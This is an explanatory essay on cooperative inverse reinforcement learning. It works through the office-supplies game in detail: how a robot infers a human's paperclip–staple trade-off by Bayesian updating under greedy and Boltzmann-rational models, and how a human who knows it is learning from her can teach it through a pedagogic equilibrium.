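# How a robot infers a human's trade-off between two goods, and how the human can teach it, in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

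## The problem of an unknown trade-off between two goods

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is a mathematical model of a robot that works for a human without knowing exactly what she wants. The robot learns about her wishes by watching what she does. She knows this, so she can choose her actions partly to teach it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) introduced the model in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and illustrated it with a game about office supplies that is small enough to solve by hand.

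In the game, a human wants paperclips and staples. She goes first and makes two items, which can be two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot sees what she made and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. After that the game is over. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple 1 − θ, where θ, the trade-off weight, is a number from 0 to 1. If the two of them together make *p* paperclips and *q* staples, the reward (the number that measures how well things went for her) is

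θ*p* + (1 − θ)*q*.

At θ = 1 she cares only about paperclips, at θ = 0 only about staples, and at θ = 0.5 she is indifferent between them. She knows θ and the robot does not.

The game depends on the robot making more items when it splits its effort (50 of each good) than when it specialises (90 of one). The human makes two items whatever she does. If the robot made only 45 of each by splitting, specialising in the good she prefers would never be worse, and the robot would only need to learn which good that was. With 50 of each, splitting is the robot's best choice for a middle range of θ. The human has no such range when she works alone. When θ = 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02, one of each 1.00 and two paperclips 0.98, so on her own she makes two staples. From the robot, 90 staples are worth 45.9, 90 paperclips 44.1 and 50 of each 50, so she would like it to make 50 of each.

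The robot starts with a prior, its probabilities for θ before it sees the human act. Here the prior is uniform, so every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. If the robot had to act on the prior alone, it would make 50 of each good, because those are worth 50 in total at any θ, while 90 of either good are worth only 45 on average. After it sees what the human made, it revises the prior into a posterior, its probabilities for θ given her action.

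A policy is a complete rule for acting. The human's policy specifies a demonstration for every possible value of θ. The robot's policy specifies an output for each of the three demonstrations it might see, so the robot has 27 possible policies. A best response is the policy that earns the most against a given policy of the other player. Suppose the robot makes 50 of each good whatever it sees. Then the human cannot influence it, so her best response is to make two staples when θ is below one half and two paperclips when it is above. This demonstration is greedy, meaning it is best for her at that moment without regard to what the robot will learn. If the human is greedy, the robot can conclude from two staples that θ is below one half. Its posterior is then uniform between 0 and 0.5, and 90 staples are worth 67.5 on average, against 50 for the split. The robot's best response is therefore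 to copy her on a larger scale. But when the robot does this, for some values of θ near one half the human does better with a mixed demonstration, one of each good, than with a greedy one. This back-and-forth stops at an equilibrium, a pair of policies that are best responses to each other.

### Inferring what someone values from what she does

Reinforcement learning is the branch of AI in which a machine is given a reward function and works out how to behave. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the machine observes a person's behaviour and infers her reward function, assuming that she acts optimally, or nearly so. Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, gives the example of a robot that wonders whether a traveller prefers aisle seats. She accepts the window seat the airline has assigned her without opening the seat map, though she was probably in no hurry. The robot should now think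 it more likely that she is indifferent, or even likes windows. Among the method's successes, Russell describes work by Pieter Abbeel, who co-wrote the 2016 paper, on model helicopters that learned aerobatics from expert pilots. The helicopters inferred the path the pilots were trying to fly, and ended up flying it better than the pilots did. Copying the pilots' control movements worked badly, because conditions never repeat exactly.

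The robot could apply IRL to the office supplies problem by watching the human, inferring θ and acting on it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find two faults in this plan, only one of which is easy to repair.

The easy problem is whose reward the robot ends up maximising. A robot that observes someone in the morning will correctly learn that she wants coffee. If it adopts her reward function as its own, it will try to get coffee for itself, which doesn't help her. This confusion does no harm in the case of the helicopter, because the machine is supposed to do the same thing as the pilot. The solution is to give the robot one fixed objective, to maximise the human's reward, and to have it treat what it learns about her as information about that objective.

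The second fault is the assumption that the human behaves as if nobody were watching. Someone who makes herself a cup of coffee as efficiently as possible is a poor coffee teacher. If she wanted the robot to learn, she would explain the steps, show it where the spare coffee is and warn it about leaving the pot on the hot plate. The robot might ask what the button with the steam symbol does. In Russell's example, a robot in medical school is learning surgery. The surgeon points out mistakes she is not making and describes plans for emergencies that are not happening. These explanations make no sense as a way of operating on the patient, so an IRL algorithm that assumes the surgeon is only operating cannot interpret them.

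These examples rely on speech and gesture, which the office-supplies game doesn't have. In the game, the human can teach only by making something other than what is best for her, which is a narrow kind of teaching. The coffee and surgery examples are therefore better evidence that people change their behaviour for a learner than that they change it in this way. A teaching human considers how her demonstration will affect the robot's later action when she chooses it. A literal robot interprets every demonstration as greedy, as standard IRL does.

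### The parts of a cooperative game

CIRL deals with both faults by treating the human and the robot as two players who receive the same reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define such a game by a list of parts, and the office-supplies game has a specific version of each.

| Part | In general | In the office-supplies game |
|---|---|---|
| States | The situations the world can be in | The number of paperclips, the number of staples and the round |
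| Human's actions | What she can do | Two paperclips, one of each, or two staples |
| Robot's actions | What it can do | 90 paperclips, 50 of each, or 90 staples |
| Transitions | The probability of each next state, given the present state and both actions | No chance involved: the stock grows by what the player whose turn it is has made, and the round goes up by one |
| θ | A fixed parameter of the reward that only the human observes | The trade-off weight, from 0 to 1 |
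| Shared reward | A function of state, actions and θ that both players receive | θ for each new paperclip, 1 − θ for each new staple |
| Prior | Probabilities for the starting state and θ | No stock at the start; θ uniform between 0 and 1 |
| Discount factor | A number from 0 to 1 that shrinks later rewards | 1, so that the robot's items count in full |

At the start of the game, θ is drawn from the prior, and only the human sees it. In each round, both players see the state, choose their actions, receive the same reward and observe each other's action. In the office-supplies game, the two players take turns, so the robot's action has no effect in the first round and the human's has none in the second.

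Because the human and the robot share a reward, she has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, though neither has been told to. Both gain when the robot is better informed, because it then makes things she values more highly. Economists study a related situation, the principal–agent problem, in which an employer designs incentives for an employee who has goals of his own. The robot in a CIRL game has no goals of its own, so it can fail her only because she knows something that it does not.

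The definition assumes that both players know the prior, which is a stronger assumption than it looks. In a review published by NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, one reviewer found this strange, because the human presumably does not draw her own preferences from a distribution. The reviewer suggested treating the prior as only the robot's initial belief about those preferences. That is the natural reading for the office-supplies game, but the human must still know the prior fairly well. She can choose her best demonstration only if she can predict how the robot will react, and its reaction depends on its prior.

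The office-supplies game is a two-phase form of CIRL that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use to model apprenticeship. In the learning phase, the human and the robot take turns acting while the robot learns a task from the human. In the deployment phase, the robot performs the task alone. CIRL in general has no such phases, and in larger games the two may work side by side and keep adjusting to each other for many steps. In the office-supplies game, each phase is a single action, so the robot must act on what it believes after one demonstration. It cannot first ask a question, try something out or receive a correction.

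θ can take any value between 0 and 1, but with three possible demonstrations, the human can sort these values into three groups at most. Three groups are enough if the human and the robot draw the boundaries between them in suitable places, because the robot has only three outputs to choose from and only needs to know which one is best for θ.

### Where the example comes from

The 2016 paper uses this small game as a counterexample to show that greedy demonstrations are not always the human's best response to a robot that expects them. One such game is enough to prove this. The paper gives the rules and the answer, and leaves the working to a supplement.

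Stuart Russell, another co-author, went on using the game to explain the idea to wider audiences. His slides for a 2019 talk, *Provably Beneficial AI* (Russell, 2019), fix θ at 0.49 and give the rewards in dollars, with $51.00 for the human who makes one of each and $46.92 for the one who makes two staples. The slides also contrast the first three editions of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, his textbook with Peter Norvig, which take the machine's objective as given, with the fourth, which treats it as a latent variable that the machine has to infer. That is the general idea behind CIRL, but the slides do not connect the office-supplies game itself with the textbook.

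*Human Compatible*, Russell's book for general readers from the same year, retells the game at some length. He calls it the paperclip game and presents it as the first example of an "assistance game", his name for any situation in which a robot tries to satisfy human preferences it does not know. The human is now called Harriet and the robot Robbie. Their choices are the same as in 2016, but the weight is now a price. Harriet might value a paperclip at 45¢ and a staple at 55¢, and the two prices always add up to a dollar because only their ratio matters. In the solution Russell gives, she makes one of each when a paperclip is worth between 44.6¢ and 55.4¢ to her, which agrees with the 2016 result after rounding.

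Two of his claims about that solution are slightly too strong. One is that Robbie, without ever learning Harriet's exact preferences, acts just as he would if he knew them. This is true for nearly every price. But at 44.5¢ a paperclip, Harriet makes two staples and Robbie then makes 90 more, worth $49.95 to her. If he had known the price, he would have made 50 paperclips and 50 staples, worth $50. The difference is a matter of cents, and it occurs only in two price ranges, each about a tenth of a cent wide.

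The other claim, that there is "only one equilibrium solution", matters more, and a reversed code is a counterexample. Suppose Harriet makes two paperclips to request 90 staples, two staples to request 90 paperclips, and, as before, one of each to request 50 of each. If she values paperclips at 10¢, following the code earns her 20¢ from her own two paperclips and $81 from Robbie's staples. Making two staples would earn her $1.80 plus $9 from Robbie's 90 paperclips, and making one of each would earn her $51. So she follows the code, and Robbie is right to read her two paperclips as a request for staples. If she switches between the options at paperclip values of about 44.3¢ and 55.7¢, neither of them can gain by changing policy alone, whatever value she places on paperclips. The reversed code is therefore an equilibrium, although in this example it earns $1.60 less than the sensible one.

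Hadfield-Menell (2021) gives the fullest treatment of the game in his doctoral thesis, *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*. He includes the proof that the conference paper left to its supplement, writes *w* for the weight and *U* for the reward, and calls a pair of policies that are best responses to each other a "pedagogic equilibrium". He also uses a different game to prove that such an equilibrium is not always the best the two players could do together. The human and the robot therefore have to arrive at the same pair of policies, as well as find a pair that fit each other.

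## How the robot updates its belief and decides what to make

After the human makes her two items, the robot updates its probabilities for θ and then chooses what to make. The choice is easier to work out than the update, and it helps to start there because the robot needs only one number from its posterior to choose.

### Why only the mean of θ counts

Let *m* be the mean of the posterior, which is the average of all possible values of θ, each weighted by its probability. Ninety paperclips are worth 90θ. The robot doesn't know θ, so it averages 90θ over the posterior and gets 90*m*. Similarly, it values 90 staples at 90(1 − *m*). Fifty of each are worth 50 whatever θ is.

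The robot compares 90*m*, 90(1 − *m*) and 50. Making 90 paperclips is best when *m* is above 5/9 (about 0.556), and making 90 staples is best when *m* is below 4/9 (about 0.444). In between, the robot should make 50 of each.

The robot's best choice depends on the mean of its posterior over θ, not on the spread. A robot that is certain θ is 0.5 and one that gives even odds to θ = 0 and θ = 1 both have a mean of 0.5, so both should make 50 of each good. The second robot knows that the human has no use for one of the goods, but not which one. If it guessed and made 90 of one good, they would be worth 45 to her on average, whereas 50 of each are worth 50.

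The robot can also choose wrongly if it considers only the most probable value of θ. Suppose it gives a probability of 60% to θ = 0.5 and 40% to θ = 0.9. If θ were 0.5, the best choice would be 50 of each good. But the mean of θ is 0.66, so 90 paperclips are worth 59.4 on average, while 50 of each are worth 50.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, for apprenticeship games in general, the robot's best policy in the deployment phase is the one that would be best if θ equaled its posterior mean. Their proof extends a theorem from *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007), which studies a machine that watches an expert and then acts in the same environment. The environment can have many states, and actions can have uncertain results. The machine should lose as little reward as possible compared with someone who knows the expert's reward function.

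The proof uses the same step as the paperclip calculation. A policy's total reward is a weighted sum of the rewards in the states it passes through, and the weights depend on the policy and the environment but not on the rewards. Because the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages, a policy earns on average exactly what it would earn if every state had its mean reward. The policy that is best for the mean rewards is therefore best on average.

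Ramachandran and Amir slightly overstate this result when they say that the same policy minimises the expected loss however one combines the losses from different starting states. The proof works if one adds the losses up. If one counts only the largest loss, another policy can do better, because a choice that is slightly worse on average may incur a loss only when some other choice incurs one at least as large anyway. This doesn't affect the office-supplies robot, which makes a single decision from a single state.

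The mean of the robot's belief is enough to choose an action here because the reward is linear in θ and the robot learns nothing more before it acts. If a paperclip were worth θ² instead, 90 paperclips would be worth 22.5 to a human with θ = 0.5, but 45 on average if θ were equally likely to be 0 or 1, even though the mean is 0.5 in both cases. The mean would also not be enough if the robot could first ask the human which good she prefers. A robot certain that θ = 0.5 would gain nothing from the answer, while one that gives even odds to 0 and 1 would raise its expected reward from 50 to 90. When a robot can still gather information, the value of that information depends on the spread of its belief.

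### Why averaging the ratio goes wrong

One could also describe the human's preferences by the ratio *r* = θ/(1 − θ), the number of staples she would accept in exchange for one paperclip. The thresholds 4/9 and 5/9 then become ratios of 4/5 and 5/4, and a robot that knows θ makes the same choice either way.

They are not equivalent for an uncertain robot. With a uniform prior on θ, the ratio has a median of 1, because θ is as likely to be below one half as above it. Its mean is infinite, because the ratio grows so quickly as θ approaches 1 (it is 99 at θ = 0.99 and 999 at θ = 0.999). A robot that compared this mean with 5/4 would make 90 paperclips before seeing any demonstration. If it instead averaged the inverse ratio, the number of paperclips per staple, it would make 90 staples, because that mean is also infinite. Both choices are wrong, since 50 of each is the best output under the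 prior.

Averaging the ratios causes trouble even when the average is finite. If θ is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8, the ratio θ/(1 − θ) is either 0.25 or 4. The average is 2.125, which corresponds to a θ of 0.68. A robot that used this figure would make 90 paperclips, worth 45 on average. Averaging the inverse ratios also gives 2.125, but in favour of staples.

Using the ratio *r* means measuring the human's reward in staples. A batch of *p* paperclips and *q* staples is then worth *rp* + *q*, which is the original reward divided by 1 − θ. For any one value of θ, this division doesn't change which batch is best. But the robot averages over many values of θ, and it would divide the reward by a different number for each. As a result, θ = 0.8 would count four times as much as θ = 0.2 simply because of the choice of unit.

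Requiring the two values to add up to 1 is therefore an assumption that affects the model's results. It determines how much a gain under one possible set of preferences counts against a gain under another when Robbie doesn't know which set Harriet has. Russell's remark that only the ratio of the two values matters is correct for Harriet, who knows them, but it holds for Robbie only after someone has fixed their sum. A designer who thinks that a staple is worth about the same to everyone, and that people differ only over paperclips, should use a different reward function and would get different thresholds.

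### What the robot learns from a greedy human

The robot uses Bayes' rule to get from the prior to the posterior. It multiplies the prior probability of each value of θ by the likelihood, which is the probability that the human would have given this demonstration if θ had that value. It then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

A literal robot assumes the human is greedy, so every likelihood it uses is either 1 or 0. If she makes two paperclips, the robot rules out the lower half of the range and leaves the relative probabilities within the upper half unchanged. The mean becomes 0.75, which is above 5/9, so the robot makes 90 paperclips. If she makes two staples, the mean becomes 0.25.

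The robot has learned nothing about where θ lies within the upper half. A human with θ = 0.51 and a human with θ = 0.99 both make two paperclips, although the first would much prefer to receive 50 of each. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, call this kind of limit an "inference ceiling". In their example, a human and a robot build a shape from blocks, and the robot has to guess which of two shapes the human wants. Placing a block at the side is the only good move for one shape and one of two equally good moves for the other. However rational the robot takes the human to be, seeing this move can at most double the odds of the first shape. If the robot started with a probability of less than one third for that shape, it still considers the other one more likely. The ceiling is lower in the office-supplies game, where seeing two paperclips does not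 change the odds between any two values of θ above one half.

Whether the robot copies the human also depends on its prior. Suppose it had started out confident that she was close to indifferent, with θ uniform between 0.4 and 0.6. After she made two paperclips, its posterior would be uniform between 0.5 and 0.6, with a mean of 0.55. This is just below the 5/9 threshold, so 90 paperclips would have an expected value of 49.5, and 50 of each would be worth 50. The robot would still make 50 of each, as it would have done without the demonstration, although its belief had changed.

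Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also work through a human who uses the mixed demonstration more often. She makes two staples if θ is below 1/3, one of each if it is between 1/3 and 2/3, and two paperclips if it is above 2/3. The calculation is the same as before, with thirds in place of halves:

| Demonstration | Posterior for θ | Mean | Robot's best output | Average worth of that output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
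| Two staples | Uniform from 0 to 1/3 | 1/6 | 90 staples | 75 |
| One of each | Uniform from 1/3 to 2/3 | 1/2 | 50 of each | 50 |
| Two paperclips | Uniform from 2/3 to 1 | 5/6 | 90 paperclips | 75 |

These thirds serve only to illustrate the update. They are not the boundaries that the human would choose for herself.

The robot makes the same things as it does for the greedy human, even though its beliefs are different, and this is true of any symmetric division. Suppose that, for some number *c* of at most one half, the human makes two staples when θ is below *c*, two paperclips when it is above 1 − *c*, and one of each in between. After two staples, the robot's mean estimate of θ is *c*/2, which is at most 0.25 and so below 4/9. After one of each, it is one half. The robot therefore doesn't need to know exactly where she draws the boundaries to answer her correctly.

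### A demonstration that a greedy human never gives

Bayes' rule gives a literal robot no posterior when it sees the human make one of each. A greedy human does this only if θ is exactly 0.5, so the likelihood is zero for every other θ, and a uniform prior gives any single value zero probability. The robot would have to divide zero by zero to rescale the product of the prior and the likelihood so that it adds up to 1.

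The robot's policy has to specify an output for each of the three demonstrations, including this one, even though it never happens. A human deciding whether to make one of each will want to know what she would get in return. Hadfield-Menell gives the robot's best response here as 50 of each. This is the natural choice, because someone who knows that the human is greedy and sees her make one of each will conclude that θ is 0.5.

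Still, this is an extra assumption. The robot could equally well conclude that the human made a slip unrelated to her preferences, in which case it has learned nothing and should keep its prior. Under the uniform prior, both interpretations lead to the same output, because that prior also has a mean of 0.5. Under other priors, the outputs can differ. Suppose the robot expected the human to lean towards paperclips, with a prior that rises linearly from zero at θ = 0 and has a mean of 2/3. If it treats the mixed demonstration as a slip, it makes 90 paperclips, worth 60 on average. If it takes the demonstration as proof that θ is 0.5, it makes 50 of each good. The assumption that the human is greedy cannot settle which interpretation is right, because it rules out the mixed demonstration that the robot observed.

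### A human who makes mistakes

The usual remedy is to assume that the human sometimes picks an action that isn't her best, and does so less often the more it costs her. In the model that Ramachandran and Amir used, the probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of its value multiplied by a constant. That constant is now commonly written β and called the rationality parameter. To the human, two paperclips are worth 2θ, one of each is worth 1, and two staples are worth 2(1 − θ). The three likelihoods are therefore

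P(two paperclips | θ) = exp(2βθ) / *Z*

P(one of each | θ) = exp(β) / *Z*

P(two staples | θ) = exp(2β(1 − θ)) / *Z*

where exp(*x*) means *e* to the power *x*, and *Z* is the sum of the three numerators, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The model goes by the names of softmax, Boltzmann choice and Boltzmann rationality.

At β = 0 the human picks each demonstration with probability one third, whatever she wants. At β = 1, a human with θ = 0.9 makes two paperclips 61% of the time, one of each 27% and two staples 12%. As β grows without limit, she almost always picks her best action, and the model turns into the greedy human. (At exactly θ = 0.5 all three demonstrations are worth the same, so she picks among them at random at any β.)

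As long as β is finite, every demonstration has a positive probability at every θ, so the robot never has to divide by zero. After the human makes one of each, the posterior is symmetric around 0.5, since the likelihood is the same at θ and at 1 − θ. Its mean is 0.5, and the robot makes 50 of each. The posterior narrows around 0.5 as β increases. At β = 10, the probability that θ is between 0.4 and 0.6 is 79%, compared with 20% before the demonstration. In the limit, all of the probability is at θ = 0.5, which justifies the reply that Hadfield-Menell gives. With the prior that leans towards paperclips, the mean after one of each falls from 0.667 at β = 0 to 0.653 at β = 1 and approaches 0.5 as β grows. The demonstration barely changes that robot's estimate when β is small, because it could easily be a slip, but it is close to proof of indifference when β is large.

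After the human makes two paperclips, the robot can no longer rule out the lower half of the range. At β = 1, the posterior density rises steadily from 0.26 at θ = 0 to 1.90 at θ = 1, whereas the prior density was 1 throughout. Numerical integration gives a posterior mean of about 0.645, so the robot makes 90 paperclips, worth about 58 on average. Repeating the calculation for other values of β gives the following.

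| β | Probability of one of each, averaged over the prior | Mean of θ after two paperclips | Robot's output after two paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 0.500 | 50 of each |
| 0.2 | 33.2% | 0.533 | 50 of each |
| 1 | 30.1% | 0.645 | 90 paperclips |
| 3 | 18.5% | 0.746 | 90 paperclips |
| 7 | 8.6% | 0.761 | 90 paperclips |
| 100 | 0.6% | 0.751 | 90 paperclips |
| No limit | 0% | 0.750 | 90 paperclips |

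The mean passes 5/9 when β is about 0.34. At lower values of β, the robot makes 50 of each whatever it sees. It still learns something from two paperclips, but not enough to justify losing the ten extra items it makes by splitting its effort.

The mean rises slightly above 0.75 before it comes back down. A fairly careful human whose θ is just above one half will often make one of each, since she loses almost nothing by doing so. Two paperclips therefore suggest that θ is some way above one half, and the robot can distinguish values at which a perfectly greedy human would make the same choice. At β = 1, two paperclips nearly double the odds of θ = 0.99 against θ = 0.51. At β = 100, they raise these odds by only about 15%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues saw a related effect in a larger navigation task, where the robot did best when it assumed an intermediate degree of rationality.

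The noisy model also shows why the robot shouldn't simply act on the most probable θ. At any β above zero, the human is more likely to make two paperclips the higher θ is, so after the robot sees two paperclips, the most probable value is always 1. A robot that acted on it would make 90 paperclips even at β = 0.01, when the human is choosing almost at random. The mean of θ is then 0.502, so the 90 paperclips have an expected value of about 45, less than the 50 the robot could have had.

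The posterior mean also has a drawback. Choi and Kim showed in 2011 that the best policy for it may disagree with what the expert did, according to the survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016). This can happen in the office-supplies game. Suppose β is 1 and the prior over θ is uniform between 0 and 0.6, so the robot expects the human to prefer staples. After the human makes two paperclips, the mean is about 0.37 and the robot makes 90 staples, but a greedy human with θ = 0.37 would never have made two paperclips.

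A result that contradicts the human's behaviour is a failure if the robot's aim is to find a reward function that explains that behaviour. But the robot is right to make staples if its aim is to earn reward for her, provided that its prior and its β are correct, because her two paperclips are then more likely to be a mistake than a sign of her preferences. The conflict can't arise with a greedy human. The robot then keeps only the values of θ that fit the demonstration, and in this game those values form an interval, so their mean fits the demonstration too.

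### Why the exponential form, and which β

Other models of mistakes would also solve the zero-probability problem, but they can lead the robot to different conclusions. Under an ε-greedy model, for example, the human is greedy most of the time and otherwise picks one of the three demonstrations at random. A demonstration of one of each could then only be a random pick, so the robot would keep its prior, whereas under the exponential model the same demonstration is evidence that θ is near the middle.

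*Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) derives the exponential form from two requirements. A better action must be more probable than a worse one, and the odds between two actions must depend only on the difference in their values, not on what else is available. With three actions, the odds of the first against the third are the odds of the first against the second multiplied by the odds of the second against the third. So if *f*(*d*) is the odds between two actions whose values differ by *d*, then *f*(*d*₁) × *f*(*d*₂) = *f*(*d*₁ + *d*₂). The only increasing functions with this property are exponentials, exp(β*d*) for some positive β. The argument needs at least three actions, and the human in the office-supplies game has exactly three.

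This is a reason to use the model, though not evidence that people behave that way. Pitis presents the requirements as rules for how an artificial agent should choose, in contrast to Luce's 1959 work, which was meant to describe human choice. The requirement about other available actions also fails when some actions are near copies of each other. For example, the human can make one paperclip and one staple in either order. If the robot counts the two orders as separate actions, the model predicts that a human with θ = 0.5 makes a mixed demonstration half the time instead of a third of the time, although nothing about her has changed. The effect here is small, since the mean after two paperclips at β = 1 moves only from 0.645 to 0.648. It could be much larger in tasks with many equivalent actions, and Lazarski and Fernández Fisac avoid it by merging equivalent block placements into one action.

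The value of β is the robot's assumption about how carefully the human chooses, and it can be wrong. Ramachandran and Amir describe their version of this constant as the observer's degree of confidence in the expert's ability to choose well.

The robot can't find the right β just by watching her choose repeatedly among the same three options, because all three likelihoods depend on β and θ only through the product β(2θ − 1). Humans with θ = 0.9 and β = 1, θ = 0.7 and β = 2, or θ = 0.55 and β = 8 all make two paperclips 61% of the time, one of each 27% and two staples 12%. Yet 90 paperclips would be best for the first two humans, and 50 of each for the third. After thousands of observations, the robot would know these percentages almost exactly but still couldn't tell which of the three humans it was dealing with.

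*Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) addresses the same ambiguity for a planner who collects preferences from several people. Its procedure first estimates the product of β and the preference weights, then estimates β by maximum likelihood and divides the product by it. To estimate β in the office-supplies game, the robot would need to see a choice between options whose difference in value doesn't depend on θ. If the human could choose between one of each item and two of each, two of each would be worth exactly 1 more to her at any θ, so the rate at which she picked one of each would reveal β.

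Most methods have the designer set β, the human's assumed level of rationality, by hand. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a test of what happens when the designer sets it wrong. The experimenters simulated experts in grid worlds at four levels of β, from random to optimal, and trained their algorithm on each expert with each of the four values. Slightly underestimating the expert's rationality appeared to work better than overestimating it, though the effect also depended on how many demonstrations the algorithm received.

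That advice doesn't carry over directly to the office-supplies game, where an error in β matters only if the estimate and the true value fall on opposite sides of 0.34. If the human makes two items of the same kind at random and the robot takes her to be careful, it makes 90 more of that kind, worth 45 on average, when 50 of each would be worth 50. If she is greedy and the robot thinks she chose nearly at random, it makes 50 of each instead of 90 of the good she prefers, which would be worth 67.5 on average. So the robot loses at most 5 on average by overestimating how carefully she chooses, and up to 17.5 by underestimating it.

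The number of demonstrations also affects what the robot makes. Ramachandran and Amir assume that the expert's policy stays the same over time, so the observer can multiply the likelihoods of successive actions. At β = 0.2, one pair of paperclips leaves the mean at 0.533, and the robot makes 50 of each good. A second pair would raise the mean to about 0.565, and the robot would switch to 90 paperclips. If the human were greedy, the second pair would not change the robot's belief any further.

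Some researchers have also questioned whether a single β can describe a person. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback, which learns a reward function from people's choices between pairs of model outputs. It proposes letting β vary from one choice to the next according to how reliable the person's judgement is likely to be, so that doubtful choices count for less. An office-supplies robot could likewise use a lower β if it had reason to think the human was in a hurry when she made her two items.

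A robot that uses a noisy likelihood still interprets the human literally. The exponentials include only the values of the human's own two items, not the value of what the robot will make afterwards. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore class such models as variations on the greedy demonstration. If the human makes one of each because she wants 50 of each, the robot will attribute her choice to indifference or carelessness, and it will respond by making 50 of each at any β.

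## Why a human who knows the learner may make one of each

A literal robot copies the human on a larger scale, so if she makes one of each good, it makes 50 of each. A human who knows this can predict the robot's output before she makes anything. When she chooses which two items to make, she is therefore also choosing what the robot will make.

### Choosing between three totals

If she makes two staples, she ends up with 92 staples. One of each leads to 51 paperclips and 51 staples, and two paperclips lead to 92 paperclips. To her, these totals are worth

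92(1 − θ), 51 and 92θ.

One of each is worth more than two paperclips when 51 > 92θ, or θ is below 51/92 (about 0.554). It is worth more than two staples when 51 > 92(1 − θ), or θ is above 41/92 (about 0.446). Her best response to the literal robot is therefore to make two staples when θ is below 41/92, two paperclips when it is above 51/92, and one of each in between. Under the uniform prior, θ has a 10/92 (about 11%) chance of being in the middle range.

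Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give θ = 0.49 as an example, where a greedy human would make two staples.

| Demonstration | Worth of her two items | Worth of the robot's items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50.00 | 51.00 |
| Two paperclips | 0.98 | 44.10 | 45.08 |

She loses 0.02 on her own items by making one of each but gains 4.10 on the robot's, a net gain of 4.08.

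For any θ below one half, the mixed demonstration reduces her immediate reward by 1 − 2θ and changes the value of the robot's output by 90θ − 40. As θ approaches one half, the loss approaches zero and the gain approaches 5, the most she can gain by departing from the greedy demonstration. As θ falls, the loss grows and the gain shrinks, until both are about 0.109 at θ = 41/92.

This is slightly above 4/9, the value at which a robot that knew θ would switch from 90 staples to 50 of each. Between the two values, she would rather receive 50 of each from the robot, but she would gain less from that than she would lose by making one of each herself. When a paperclip is worth 44.5¢, for example, Russell's Harriet makes two staples, because making one of each would cost her 11¢ and the robot's better output would gain her only 5¢.

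The gap is narrow because the human's two items are so few compared with the robot's 90 or 100. If she could make 90 of one good or 45 of each, she would make some of each only when θ was between 0.472 and 0.528. However many items she could make, there would still be a range of θ in which she made both goods, because the robot makes ten more items when it splits its effort.

### The theorem and its premises

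This calculation is the core of the proof of Theorem 3 in the 2016 paper, which is Theorem 14 in Hadfield-Menell's thesis. The theorem concerns apprenticeship games and supposes that the robot's policy is a best response to a greedy human. It then claims that, in some of these games, the human's best response to that robot is not to be greedy. If *E* is the greedy policy and br(·) means "a best response to", the claim is that

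br(br(*E*)) ≠ *E*.

In the office-supplies game, br(*E*) is the robot that copies, and br(br(*E*)) is the rule with boundaries at 41/92 and 51/92. Between those boundaries, this rule differs from *E* except at θ = 0.5, where the greedy human in the proof also makes one of each.

The result depends on the shared reward. If the robot's items were worth nothing to the human, she would care only about her own two, and the greedy demonstration would be best.

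The proof also depends on how the robot responds to one of each. A greedy human makes one of each only when θ is exactly 0.5, which has probability zero, so the robot could respond with 90 paperclips and its policy would still be a best response in expected reward. But one of each would then bring the human a total of 1 + 90θ, which is never more than the larger of 92θ and 92(1 − θ). Being greedy would be optimal for her, so the counterexample would fail.

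It would be odd for a robot to respond like this, because 50 of each is the natural output under a uniform prior. The theorem therefore still holds, provided the robot responds sensibly to a demonstration it doesn't expect. The same condition applies to the 2016 paper's stronger remark that the greedy policy is not part of any equilibrium.

Hadfield-Menell states the thesis version for a noisy human with rationality parameter β, although his proof uses a perfectly greedy one. The extension to a noisy human is simple in this game. When β is above about 0.34, the robot copies just as it does for a greedy human, so the human's best response has the same boundaries as before. When β is lower, the robot makes 50 of each whatever she demonstrates, so she has no reason to teach it and should be greedy. Her behaviour still differs from the noisy behaviour the robot expects, but only because she makes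 no mistakes.

### Why the robot can keep its policy

The human has changed her policy, so the robot's policy may no longer be a best response to it. The three totals already show that her new policy is a best response to the robot's, so only the robot's policy still needs checking.

Suppose she follows the rule with boundaries at 41/92 and 51/92. When she makes two paperclips, θ is uniform between 51/92 and 1, with a mean of 143/184, or about 0.777. The mean is about 0.223 when she makes two staples and 0.5 when she makes one of each. The robot makes 50 of each when the mean is between 4/9 and 5/9, so its best responses in these three cases are still 90 paperclips, 90 staples and 50 of each, respectively. Since the robot doesn't change its policy, the human has no reason to change hers again, and the two policies form an equilibrium.

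Only the human has to depart from the policy she would follow if nobody were learning from her. A literal robot already makes the right things, although its beliefs are slightly wrong. After she makes two paperclips, it estimates θ at 0.75 and expects its 90 paperclips to be worth 67.5, but they are worth 69.9 on average to the humans who give this demonstration. After she makes one of each, it is certain that θ is 0.5, although θ could be anything from 0.446 to 0.554. A pragmatic robot, which knows that the human is teaching, would get both estimates right. It would earn no more reward, because the more accurate estimates don't move the mean of θ across a threshold at which the robot should make something different.

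With a narrower prior, the corrections would matter. If θ is uniform between 0.4 and 0.6, a literal robot makes 50 of each whatever the human makes, so the human should be greedy. Neither would then gain by changing policy if the other didn't.

But suppose she made two paperclips only when θ was above 51/92, and the robot knew this. After seeing two paperclips, its estimate of θ would be 0.577, so 90 paperclips would be worth 51.9 on average, more than 50. The same holds for staples, so both players would gain if they changed together. The human's ability to improve matters on her own in the 2016 game therefore depends on the numbers in that game.

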